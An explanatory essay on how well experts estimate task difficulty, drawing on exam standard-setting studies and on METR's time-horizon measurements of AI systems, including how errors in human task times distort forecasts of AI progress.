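One student's answers are a better guide to difficulty than they may seem, because she gets most of the easy questions right and most of the hard ones wrong. On a paper with right-or-wrong questions, an average pass rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, her answers should correlate at about 0.44 (22/50) with the pass rates. The combined answers of five students should correlate at about 0.74. But Ofqual's judges made a series of comparisons to get a result that an exam board could have matched by asking one typical student to sit the paper.

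The judges may have done slightly better than this suggests. In a pairwise study, they decide which question is harder to answer correctly, but facility includes partial marks, and a candidate can get half the marks on a four-mark question without reaching the answer. When Benton replaced facility with the percentage of candidates who got full marks, the correlations rose to between 0.39 and 0.73. Yet predictions of that percentage were less accurate than predictions of facility had been. This is possible because a correlation measures how closely two sets of values vary together, not how far predictions are from the actual results.

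### Why a high correlation can mislead

A correlation compares the experts' errors with the spread of difficulties in the test. To see the errors themselves, Benton calculated the residual standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a question's real facility and the facility one would predict from its judged difficulty. The formula is

residual SD = SD × √[(1 − r²)(n − 1)/(n − 2)]

where SD is the standard deviation of the facilities, r is their correlation with judged difficulty, and n is the number of questions. The last fraction is a small correction, needed because the researcher fits the prediction line to the same questions.

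For Unit 1 Foundation (SD = 28.2, r = −0.57, n = 30), someone who guessed the paper's average for every question would typically be off by 28.2 points. Using the judges' ratings would reduce that error by about a sixth, to 28.2 × √[(1 − 0.57²) × 29/28] = 23.6 points. Halving the error would require a correlation of about 0.87 in magnitude.

The formula also shows that the same errors give a higher correlation when a test has a wider range of difficulties. If judges are typically off by 20 points, the correlation is about 0.42 when the facilities have a standard deviation of 22, and 0.82 when the standard deviation is 35. An examiner can raise the correlation by adding a few sums like 3 + 4 to a GCSE paper, because every judge will see that they are the easiest questions, even if the judges are no better at judging the others.

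Real data from Unit 1 Foundation and Unit 2 Higher show that a stronger correlation doesn't guarantee better predictions. Judgments correlated more than twice as strongly with facility on Unit 1 Foundation as on Unit 2 Higher, but the predictions were about three points worse. Benton found the same pattern in earlier studies. For a multiple-choice test in road haulage and passenger transport, the correlation was only 0.18, and the researchers wondered why the method had failed. Yet the residual was 16.9 points, smaller than the 18.9 points in Attali and colleagues' study, where the correlation was 0.79.

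Benton overstates this a little. In the road haulage test, the standard deviation of the facilities was 16.9, the same as the prediction error, so the judges contributed nothing. Their predictions were close only because the questions were all about equally hard. Attali and colleagues' SAT judges cut the error by a third, from 28.2 to 18.9. In Unit 1 Foundation, the spread was also 28.2, but the judges cut the error by only a sixth, so spread can't explain why the SAT judges did better. They may have had easier material, or gained from seeing seven questions side by side. Lorge and Kruglov's judges did better still, with a residual of 13.7 against a spread of 25.1, perhaps because the difficulty of an arithmetic question depends mostly on the sums it contains.

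A wide range of difficulty helps a forecaster who wants to rank tasks, since tasks that are far apart are easy to put in order. But a high correlation on a wide range doesn't show that an expert can rank a narrower list equally well. An expert whose judgments had a correlation of 0.8 on tasks from trivial to nearly impossible may do little better than chance on five tasks that all look about two years away.

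### From single questions to whole papers

Errors on single questions might not matter if they cancelled out over a whole exam paper. To test this, Benton took Unit 3 Foundation, which had the most questions and one of the two highest correlations, and split it at random into two 50-mark halves 100 times. In 28 of the splits, the half judged harder was actually easier, compared with about 50 expected from guessing. Some of those splits were presumably close calls, but even halves with equal judged difficulty could differ by about five marks in actual difficulty.

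The errors do cancel to some extent. If each prediction is off by about 20% of the marks for its question, and the errors are independent, the typical error for the whole paper is

0.2 × √(sum of the squared maximum marks)

Unit 1 Foundation has twelve questions worth 1 mark, ten worth 2, four worth 3 and four worth 4. The squares of the marks for all the questions add up to 12 + 40 + 36 + 64 = 152. The square root of 152 is 12.3, and a fifth of that is 2.5 marks. A 95% range is therefore about ten marks wide on a 60-mark paper, which gives an examiner only a vague idea of where to put the grade boundary.

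Even this is a best case. An Ofqual study of science exams found that questions from one exam board were harder than questions from another board that had been judged equally difficult. Such errors are all in the same direction, so they add up over an exam paper instead of cancelling out.

Bramley compared expert judgment with another easily gathered source of evidence, the results of a small sample of candidates. Using data from 15,731 candidates, he built two 60-mark tests and simulated judges whose estimates correlated with real difficulty at either 0.6, a typical figure for Angoff studies, or 0.9, a very optimistic one. Each method had to find the mark on the second test that was equivalent to a given mark on the first. The 0.6 judges came within one mark about half the time and missed by three or more about a quarter of the time. The 0.9 judges came within one mark in 75% to 80% of cases.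 Statistical equating based on the results of 90 randomly chosen candidates per test was more accurate than the 0.6 judges but less accurate than the 0.9 judges. When the 90 candidates came from only three schools, it was slightly less accurate than the 0.6 judges.

This result makes judges look far more useful than Benton's comparison with a single student does, but the two tasks differ. Different groups of candidates took Bramley's two tests, so he had to use a third test to estimate how much abler one group was, which added error. He expects that giving both tests to the same small group would be significantly more accurate. His simulated judges also had an advantage over real ones because he gave their estimates the right average and spread.

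Experts' judgments can still look accurate for whole tests, because tests made to the same specification tend to be about equally hard anyway. In *Using Judgmental Estimates of Item Difficulty to Assemble Test Forms*, Carlson and Smith (1995) put together tests that were equally hard according to judges' estimates, and found that the judged pass marks differed from statistically equated ones by only one or two points. Benton argues that setting boundaries from judged difficulty would be barely more accurate than never moving them. A panel therefore deserves credit only for improving on the assumption that a test is about as hard as the last one.

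### What shifts a judge's estimate

Judges tend to think a question is hard if they can't answer it themselves. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions and then estimate how borderline candidates would do on them. The estimates were significantly lower for questions the judge had got wrong. *Effect of Content Knowledge on Angoff‐Style Standard Setting Judgments* (Margolis, Mee and colleagues, 2016), a study of medical licensing exams, found that the effect remained after allowing for each question's perceived difficulty and each judge's strictness. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because hard questions are hard for judges too. Giving judges the correct answer didn't have the same effect as knowing it.

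Angoff panels usually make every judge rate every question. A question on an unfamiliar topic may seem harder than it is, which lowers the pass mark, and Clauser and Hambleton (2014) conclude that letting judges skip such questions would avoid this. In a forecast, the same bias could make every specialist overrate the difficulty of tasks outside her own field, and giving her a worked solution apparently won't correct it. The forecaster can at least record which tasks each expert could do herself and check whether her judgments differ between those tasks and the rest.

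Experts judge difficulty better than non-experts, but how much better depends on who the non-experts are. In *Methodological and Psychometric Issues in Setting Cutoff Scores Using the Angoff Method*, Maurer, Alexander and colleagues (1991) found that experts' estimates were more accurate and more consistent than those of people who were clearly not experts. Among people who all know the subject, the differences may be small. In a pilot for *A level and AS mathematics An evaluation of the expected item difficulty*, teachers judged questions only slightly better than PhD students in mathematics did. PhD students can presumably solve school problems at least as well as teachers, so the teachers' advantage probably came from knowing the pupils.

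Training experts has had less encouraging results. Bejar's *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* describes seven three-hour sessions in which four test developers estimated the difficulty of questions on written English. The developers worked at the Educational Testing Service, the company behind the SAT, and had between 3 and 20 years' experience with such tests. In the early sessions they wrote down an estimate for each question, discussed it, estimated again and then saw the real figures. Later they studied one type of grammatical error at a time, along with the average difficulty for each type. They tried to work out what made a question hard but reported that they could not.

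In the final test, the four judges rated 100 new questions. Their agreement had risen sharply after training, with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.91 on the two halves, but Bejar considered their accuracy far too low for their ratings to replace trials with students. He suspected that they agreed partly because they relied on the same table of averages. Adding judges would improve accuracy, but slowly. Bejar estimated that 20 judges would cost $2,000 for a 50-question set, compared with about $4,000 for a real trial, assuming he could find 20 qualified people.

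Discussion alone may not improve judges' estimates. Cambridge Assessment ran two Angoff meetings with the same seven judges, on two multiple-choice tests for fitness instructors. At one meeting, the judges only discussed the questions. The correlation between their estimates and borderline candidates' results was 0.23 before the meeting and 0.19 after it. A sample of seven judges and 27 questions is too small to show that discussion does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

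### Does showing results improve judgment or replace it?

At the second of these meetings, the judges also saw what percentage of all candidates had answered each question correctly. They changed about twice as many estimates, and the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Kolesnikova and colleagues cite an experiment with a larger rise, from 0.34 to 0.66, on questions for which judges saw results.

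These gains don't show that anyone became a better judge. The researchers scored the fitness judges against the results of borderline candidates, which were included in the results the judges had already seen. A judge who knew nothing about fitness would also have improved by copying the percentages into her form.

Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, tested whether experts copy performance data or weigh it against their own knowledge. They gave experts working on a medical licensing exam real results for some questions and altered results for others. Experts who weighed the data should have resisted the false figures at least somewhat, but the experts in the study changed their estimates substantially whether the data were accurate or not.

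Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, repeated this but warned three panels that some of the figures were wrong, without saying which. The warned judges relied on the data less than judges in similar studies had, but how much they changed their judgments still didn't seem to depend much on whether a figure was correct. Judges' use of the data matters to candidates because, in most of the exercises covered by *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges’ Cut Scores*, showing judges results shifted the pass mark enough to change fail rates noticeably.

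If results exist for a question, the organisers could use them directly. A better test of judgment is therefore whether seeing results for some questions improves estimates for others. The evidence on this is limited. In one experiment from the 1950s, half the judges saw data on 30 of 150 questions, and their estimates were not significantly better than those of the other half. In a later experiment with more judges, the correlations were slightly higher with data (0.85 to 0.87) than without (0.80 to 0.84). Experts may therefore learn little from seed tasks, tasks of known difficulty placed among the others, but these tasks are still useful for correcting experts' estimates. Maurer and colleagues adjusted judges' estimates using past results and found this potentially useful for making the pass mark more accurate.

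### What carries over to forecasting

Experts who judge the difficulty of exam questions know what kind of people will answer them. A teacher has watched hundreds of pupils attempt similar questions, and next year's pupils will be much like this year's. Experts who judge tasks for AI systems, or for a team working on a problem nobody has solved, have far less evidence to use.

Exam studies suggest that this makes estimates less accurate. Impara and Plake's teachers did worse when they had to pick out the borderline pupils in their minds than when they judged the whole group. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025), three professors at the University of Groningen estimated pass rates for 112 true-or-false questions from two courses they had never taught. Kolesnikova and colleagues report that language models' direct estimates correlated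 only 0.05 to 0.35 with real difficulty but still beat the professors', so knowing the subject was evidently not enough to estimate difficulty well.

In other respects, judging exam questions is harder than judging tasks for a forecast. Examiners choose questions to suit one group of candidates, so few are far too easy or far too hard for them. A forecaster's list may include tasks that take ten minutes and tasks that take several months, and experts will probably rank most of the widely separated pairs correctly. The forecaster should score experts separately on pairs of similar difficulty, because a good overall score can hide near-random answers on those pairs. Exam results also don't show how well experts estimate the time a task takes. Facility ranges only from 0 to 100, which limits how wrong an estimate can be, whereas an estimate in hours can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

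The obvious remedy in exams is to have a few candidates try the questions. A forecaster can likewise test today's AI systems on short tasks, but she can't test systems that nobody has built yet, and those are usually the ones she wants to ask experts about.

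## Software and security tasks: estimated time compared with measured time

Software tasks can show how far off experts' time estimates are, because researchers have both asked experts how long tasks take and timed people who were paid to do the same tasks. They collected these times to measure AI systems, and any errors carry over into widely quoted forecasts of AI progress.

### Working time as a measure of difficulty

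AI researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Systems start near zero on a new benchmark and improve until they get almost everything right. Researchers then write a harder one, and nobody knows how a score of 40% on it relates to 90% on the old one. Working time offers a common scale, because any task a person can finish takes some amount of time. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed describing AI systems by how much working time human experts would need to outperform them.

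METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses the time people take on tasks to measure what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. AI systems usually finish much faster than people, so the time horizon is not the time a system itself spends working.

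METR could have used other measures of difficulty, such as experts' ratings from 1 to 10 or the share of people who succeed. METR's David Rein argues in a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that these measures mostly reflect how much expertise a task needs, which many benchmarks already test. Models can solve olympiad problems that few people can, yet they often fail at errands with many simple steps. METR wants to leave expertise out and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

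The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that this hides real differences in difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein accepts this limitation of the approach. On METR's scale, the parish register in the earlier example would be harder than the chess problem.

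### How METR computes a time horizon

METR runs each AI system about eight times on each task, and then fits this formula to the results:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes people and h is the system's 50% time horizon. β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

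If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t). A system with a horizon of 60 minutes then has an 80% chance of succeeding at a 15-minute task and a 20% chance at a 4-hour task. Real systems were close to this in the 2025 paper, where the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizon.

The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the system and the task as the two competitors. A Bradley–Terry model estimates every score from the results, but METR fixes each task's score at log t and fits only h and β. The systems' results therefore can't correct a wrong time, and if every t is twice as long as it should be, every horizon will be too.

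METR then plots the horizons against the systems' release dates. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. It has grown faster since 2024, and by March 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that long.

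### Which times are measurements

Kwa and colleagues used three sets of tasks, and the times for each set came from a different procedure.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps, such as choosing the right file) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR timed its own staff |
| HCAST (software, machine learning, security, reasoning) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | METR timed outside professionals, or estimated |
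| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 7 | 8 hours each | METR fixed the time in advance |

For RE-Bench, people worked for eight hours to get the best score they could. METR counted an AI system as successful if it matched the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours. The eight hours therefore come from the test's design and don't measure how long anyone needed to finish.

Kwa and colleagues report that 148 of 169 tasks had baseline times, which METR measured by timing skilled people. More than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. For the other 21 tasks, all in HCAST, researchers estimated the time from informal trial runs and from similar tasks that someone had completed. As far as Rein recalls, one of the 21 is to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data.

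The 21 tasks with estimated times are only an eighth of the suite, but they are concentrated among the hard ones. Nine months after the paper, one of its main authors wrote in a post on its limitations that most of the longer tasks had no baselines, a point he credits to a colleague at METR. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that METR expects to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only such long tasks can show the limits of today's best systems, so those systems' time horizons depend heavily on researchers' judgment.

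Security researchers rely on estimates even more. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute says it timed experts on just over a third of its narrow security tasks. It used expert estimates for the rest and warns that these could be too high or too low. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks whose tasks had estimated times from half a second to 25 hours. Peters found that horizons doubled about every five months and that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes. The follow-up plan in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* was to pay a security expert for better estimates and reconcile them with competition results.

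Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study found that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours. METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 doesn't contradict this estimate, because METR used different tasks and timed different people.

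### How far off are the estimates?

For some tasks, a researcher estimated how long the task would take before anyone completed it under timed conditions. METR's *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (2026) compares these estimates with the geometric mean of the successful times, which it takes as the task's true length. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of that mean. The measured times also varied a lot, with about 80% of single attempts within a factor of 3 of the mean.

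Timing one person once is therefore only slightly more informative than asking a researcher, but METR can improve the measurement by timing more people. If three people complete a task and their errors are independent, 80% of the averages should be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true value. Averaging several researchers' estimates helps less if they all imagine the task the same way.

METR's figures also show how well such times would rank tasks. The percentages below are based on the assumption that errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

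| How much longer one task really is | Correct order from two estimates | Correct order from two single timings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 68% | 74% |
| 4 times | 82% | 90% |
| 10 times | 94% | 98% |

An estimate in hours is good enough to tell an afternoon's work from a week's, but not much use for telling apart two tasks when one takes twice as long as the other.

The estimates may be less accurate in practice than in this comparison. METR could check them only on tasks that somebody finished, but it relies on them for tasks that nobody finished or attempted, which are probably harder to judge. On the other hand, the measured lengths came from small numbers of attempts, and errors in them make the estimates look less accurate than they are.

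In METR's error model, estimates are too high as often as they are too low, but the longest estimates on the list will still mostly be too high. Suppose a hundred tasks would each take 8 hours. With errors of this size, about ten would get estimates above 32 hours and about ten below 2 hours. Someone who picked the tasks with the longest estimates would pick the ten worst overestimates.

Errors in the task times inflate the time horizons of the best systems, though METR isn't sure by how much. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. METR also added random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be if the times had no error. That reduced the figure for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR says the true correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

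Individual estimates can also put tasks in the wrong order. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task whose easy version is listed at 18 hours in METR's data and whose hard version is listed at 10. Nobody had completed the task under METR's conditions, so the main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had hired. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours, an incentive the contributor distrusts despite trusting the tester.

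### The time bins of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source programs such as Django and matplotlib. Contractors sorted its tasks into four bins by how long they thought an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code would need to solve them. To calculate time horizons, Kwa and colleagues gave every task in a bin the same time, the geometric mean of the bin's limits. They then had their own contractors attempt six of the tasks.

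| Bin | Time assigned to each task | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (4 tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | not measured |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (2 tasks) |
| Over 4 hours | 480 minutes | not measured |

The two longer tasks fit their bin well, but only one of the four short tasks was in the right bin. The short tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so the longest took about ten times as long as the shortest.

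The average measured time for the short tasks was more than eight times the assigned time, but the annotators aren't responsible for all of that gap. They had said only that the tasks would take under 15 minutes, and METR converted that to 3.9 minutes. The measured average was about twice the 15-minute limit.

The annotators were also asked to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, which METR's contractors had not. If finding their way around took the contractors half an hour on every task, a 3.9-minute task would take them about 34 minutes and a 120-minute task about 150, which is close to what METR measured. So the annotators may have been roughly right about the engineer they were asked to imagine. Six tasks are too few to settle this, but METR has a better test of how much familiarity matters.

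### Maintainers and contractors

For that test, METR took five problems from one of its own software projects and split one in two, making six tasks. The staff who maintain the project's code recorded how long each task took them. METR then had outside contractors attempt four of the tasks, one in a slightly different version, and ran three AI models several times on all six.

Maintainers graded the solutions as they would grade a colleague's work. A solution got 1 if they could accept it as is, 0.75 if it had minor flaws, 0.25 if it needed changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The last three columns show each model's average grade.

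| Task | Maintainer | Contractor (grade) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and on task 8 the contractor's solution still wasn't good enough to accept.

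The models' results fit the contractors' times much better. Three of the tasks took a maintainer five minutes each, so on the maintainers' scale they were equally hard. The models did reasonably well on two of them but almost never earned any credit on task 11, which only required simple comments in ten files. The contractor was also slower on task 11 than on the other two. Across the four tasks that contractors attempted, the models' average grades fall in exactly the order in which the contractors' times rise. (With only four tasks, that would happen by chance one time in 24.)

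The lengths of the times support the same conclusion. On METR's main suite, o1 had a 50% time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should usually succeed on tasks that take 5 to 20 minutes and fail on more than half of those that take 69 to 113. Its average grade on the four tasks was 0.43, which fits the longer times better.

Maintainers and contractors disagree because they have different solvers in mind. A maintainer who says "five minutes" is right about herself, and a contractor who says "an hour and a half" is right about someone new to the project. METR concludes that its time horizons may correspond better to the work of someone with little background in a project than to that of an experienced insider. A forecaster who uses the maintainer's five minutes on METR's scale, where 80 minutes would have been right, underestimates the time by a factor of 16, or four doublings. If time horizons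 double every 207 days, her forecast of when AI systems will manage the task will be more than two years too early.

The contractors and the models struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, and one asked what the data management program DVC was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. A contractor's time may therefore be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model if the contractor was slow only because a tool was unfamiliar.

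Familiarity also made people more consistent graders. When METR had several people grade the same solutions, the maintainers' grades correlated at 88% to 91%, and the contractors' grades at 50% to 60%.

The choice of reference solver affects security results too. Peters based many of his estimates on first solve times, which are shorter than the time a typical expert would need. When a reader pointed this out, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports a horizon based on the top 1% of human teams in a hacking competition where 3,994 teams solved at least one problem. Using slower teams would have given the same AI systems a longer horizon.

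### How errors in hours change a forecast

If all the task times on the list are wrong by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but their growth rate is still correct. Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious because they also distort the growth rate.

An annotator can rank tasks correctly by length and still distort the estimated doubling time of AI systems' horizons. Suppose one task takes 10 minutes and another takes 160 minutes, which is four doublings longer. If the best AI system's horizon grows from the first to the second in 16 months, the doubling time is 4 months. If an annotator estimates 2.5 minutes for the short task and gets the long one right, the same progress looks like six doublings, and the doubling time appears to be 2.7 months. If the annotator instead gets the short task right and estimates 40 minutes for the long one, the progress looks like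 two doublings, and the doubling time appears to be 8 months.

Something like the first error seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified. The assigned times of 3.9 and 120 minutes are 4.9 doublings apart, but the measured averages of 32.9 and 131.6 minutes are only two doublings apart. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks.

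Claude 3 Opus, one of the weaker models, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The strongest model, o1, had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes respectively. Underestimating how long the easy tasks took lowered the weak models' horizons far more than the strong models', which made progress look faster.

Kwa and colleagues consider this a likely explanation, and the timings support it. But they timed only six tasks and had results from only six models, and the two sets of tasks may also differ in other ways that affect how fast models improve on them.

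The difference in doubling time greatly affects a long forecast. Going from o1's 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes eight doublings, which would take a little over three years at 143 days each, or about a year and a half at 70 days each. An error that halves every task time on the list shifts the forecast date by only one doubling.

Errors in estimated task times distort the growth trend less when the record is long. METR's tasks range over a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so overestimating the longest ones by a factor of 4 would add two doublings and make growth look about 15% faster. Over a single year in which horizons actually doubled twice, the same error would make growth look twice as fast. In its post on limitations, METR says it expects such errors to have little effect on the long-run doubling time, but that they could distort estimates of how much progress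 sped up in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* objects that progress that year was mostly between 1 and 4 hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks.

### Failed attempts and differences between people

METR calculates a task's length only from the people who finished it. It kept 286 of about 460 attempts on HCAST, and on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Critics object that leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people attempt a task, two finish in 3 and 5 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours. Counting the other two as if they had finished in 8 hours raises it to 5.6 hours, which is still too low because they hadn't finished by then.

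The HCAST contributor adds that METR mostly stopped attempts after eight hours. A task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes 1 to 100 hours would then get about the same measured time, because METR would count only the people who finished within eight hours.

METR agrees that the bias exists, but says that many failures are weak evidence of difficulty. Rein told AXRP that some people lacked experience with a particular tool, some had technical trouble, and others got bored. The pay scheme also made it worthwhile to drop a doubtful task and start another. Counting failures, METR calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the people themselves, although it paid them for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

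Survival analysis, a method from medicine, would be better. It would treat an attempt abandoned after 6 hours as evidence that the task takes longer than 6 hours. Rein says METR would need many more attempts per task to use it well, and METR had already spent over $150,000 on timing people.

This is a fair reason not to count every failure as a sign of difficulty, but it doesn't show how many of them were. METR accepts that its lengths for long tasks may be too short. But random error and the testers' incentives push the longest estimates upwards, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

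METR has better support for how it handles differences between people. It uses the geometric mean so that one very slow person can't dominate the average, and says the ordinary mean would make times about 25% longer. Top engineers would also be faster than the professionals it hired. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the fastest time for each task, only the slowest, and with random error added to every time. The long-run trend stayed largely the same.

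The HCAST contributor expected estimated times to distort the trend more than they did. If leaving out failed human attempts makes measured tasks look too short, and incentives make estimated tasks look too long, the gap between them is exaggerated and progress appears too fast. But when the contributor removed all the estimated tasks and refitted the trend, almost nothing changed. One possible reason is that AI systems of the time nearly always failed the estimated tasks, so it hardly mattered whether METR listed them at 10 hours or 30. That reason no longer holds for systems with horizons of around 12 hours, which succeed on some of these tasks.

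## AI systems as solvers and as judges of difficulty

METR's time horizons are meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. This mostly holds on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and found that the logarithm of the time people needed explained 83% of the variation in those averages, a correlation of about −0.91.

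Predictions for individual tasks can still be far off. If time explains 83% of the variance in the tasks' average success rates, the typical error when predicting from time is √0.17, or about 41%, of their standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 35 percentage points, predictions would typically miss by about 14 points, and about one in twenty would miss by 28 or more.

Some of these misses come from noise in the human times, but tasks that take people equally long can also involve very different work. An hour of writing routine code, of a kind common on public websites, is presumably easy for a model, while an hour of finding out why an unfamiliar program crashes may not be. For example, METR had three five-minute maintenance tasks, and the models failed one of them almost every time.

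The tasks on METR's list also take anywhere from seconds to many hours, and a wide range raises the correlation, as it does with exam questions. If the logarithms of the times were half as spread out and the unexplained variation stayed the same, R² would fall from 0.83 to 0.55. With a quarter of the spread, it would fall to 0.23. A forecaster whose tasks all look like a few days' work should expect an R² closer to these lower figures.

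### Several kinds of task on one list

The puzzle study by Wang and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a list mixes kinds of task. The researchers had 104 American adults attempt all 100 puzzles, with two minutes per puzzle, and collected 100 answers to each puzzle from each of three models. People got 90.5% of the puzzles right and the models nearly all of them, so the study measures difficulty as effort (response time for people, reasoning length for models) and provides little evidence about failure.

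Human and model difficulty agreed fairly well within each type of puzzle, but across all 100 puzzles, those that were harder for humans tended to be easier for models. Six invented puzzles show how both can be true. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Puzzle | Human time | Model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic 1 | 40 seconds | 100 tokens |
| Arithmetic 2 | 50 seconds | 200 tokens |
| Arithmetic 3 | 60 seconds | 300 tokens |
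| Maze 1 | 10 seconds | 600 tokens |
| Maze 2 | 20 seconds | 700 tokens |
| Maze 3 | 30 seconds | 800 tokens |

The three arithmetic puzzles have the same order of difficulty for people and for the model, and so do the three mazes, so the correlation within each type is 1. But every arithmetic puzzle is harder than every maze for people and easier than every maze for the model, so the correlation over all six puzzles is −0.69. A forecaster who used the human times to predict which of two puzzles is harder for the model would be right about the six pairs of the same type and wrong about the nine mixed pairs.

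As a list includes more types, mixed pairs soon outnumber pairs of the same type. With five types of 20 puzzles, as in the real study, 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs are mixed, so an expert could order the puzzles within every type perfectly and still do worse than chance on the whole list.

The correlations within types average 0.59 to 0.72, but some are much weaker. For a puzzle about placing rooks on a chessboard, people's times had correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with all three models. For arithmetic, the correlation with Gemini 3.5 Flash was only 0.15, and for sudoku, the correlation with GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.17. With 20 puzzles of each type, neither is clearly different from zero.

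Over all 100 puzzles, the models agreed much more closely with each other than with people, with correlations between models of 0.76 to 0.88. Within each type of puzzle, they agreed about as well with people as with other models. The models found the same types hard, possibly because they received the puzzles as images, and tracing the walls of a maze may take them far more work than reading four numbers.

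This is consistent with METR's result, because all the puzzles took people less than two minutes, so differences between types could easily outweigh differences in length. METR's tasks are mostly of related kinds, and the longest take thousands of times as long as the shortest. If one kind of work were as hard for a model as another kind that takes people eight times as long, human completion times would be an unreliable way to rank the difficulty of tasks that take between one and five hours. A forecaster could still use them to distinguish a minute's work from a week's.

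### Two more tests of human difficulty

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) labels the difficulty of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation by counting reasoning steps, which may seem a more neutral measure than human time. The 160 easy questions require finding one fact in a passage, the 182 medium ones require combining several clauses or doing a calculation, and the 64 hard ones involve several regulations or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell from easy to medium and again from medium to hard for only 3 of 12 models. About two of the 12 would show this pattern by chance, since three levels can be ordered in six ways.

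The scoring may explain part of this failure. Pall's strict scoring rule compares a model's answer with a reference text, and a model can lose the mark by writing the right sum without "Rs." in front. When another model judged the same answers, the resulting ranking of the twelve models had a correlation of −0.27 with the strict ranking. All twelve models had the same result on 148 questions, which leaves fewer questions for testing the labels. So the labels may describe the reasoning correctly while the models lose marks for other reasons, but either way the labels would mislead a forecaster who wants to predict scores.

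*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared people and video models on 1,200 clips of simulated objects. Both saw the start of a scene and predicted whether two of the objects would touch. About 100 people judged each clip. The best model, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%, but they did well on different scenes.

| Scene | People | V-JEPA2 |
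|---|---|---|
| Rolling and sliding | 87.7% | 75.9% |
| Collision | 80.3% | 83.8% |
| Containment | 76.0% | 80.8% |
| Towers | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Drop | 74.0% | 69.7% |
| Dominoes | 68.7% | 58.2% |
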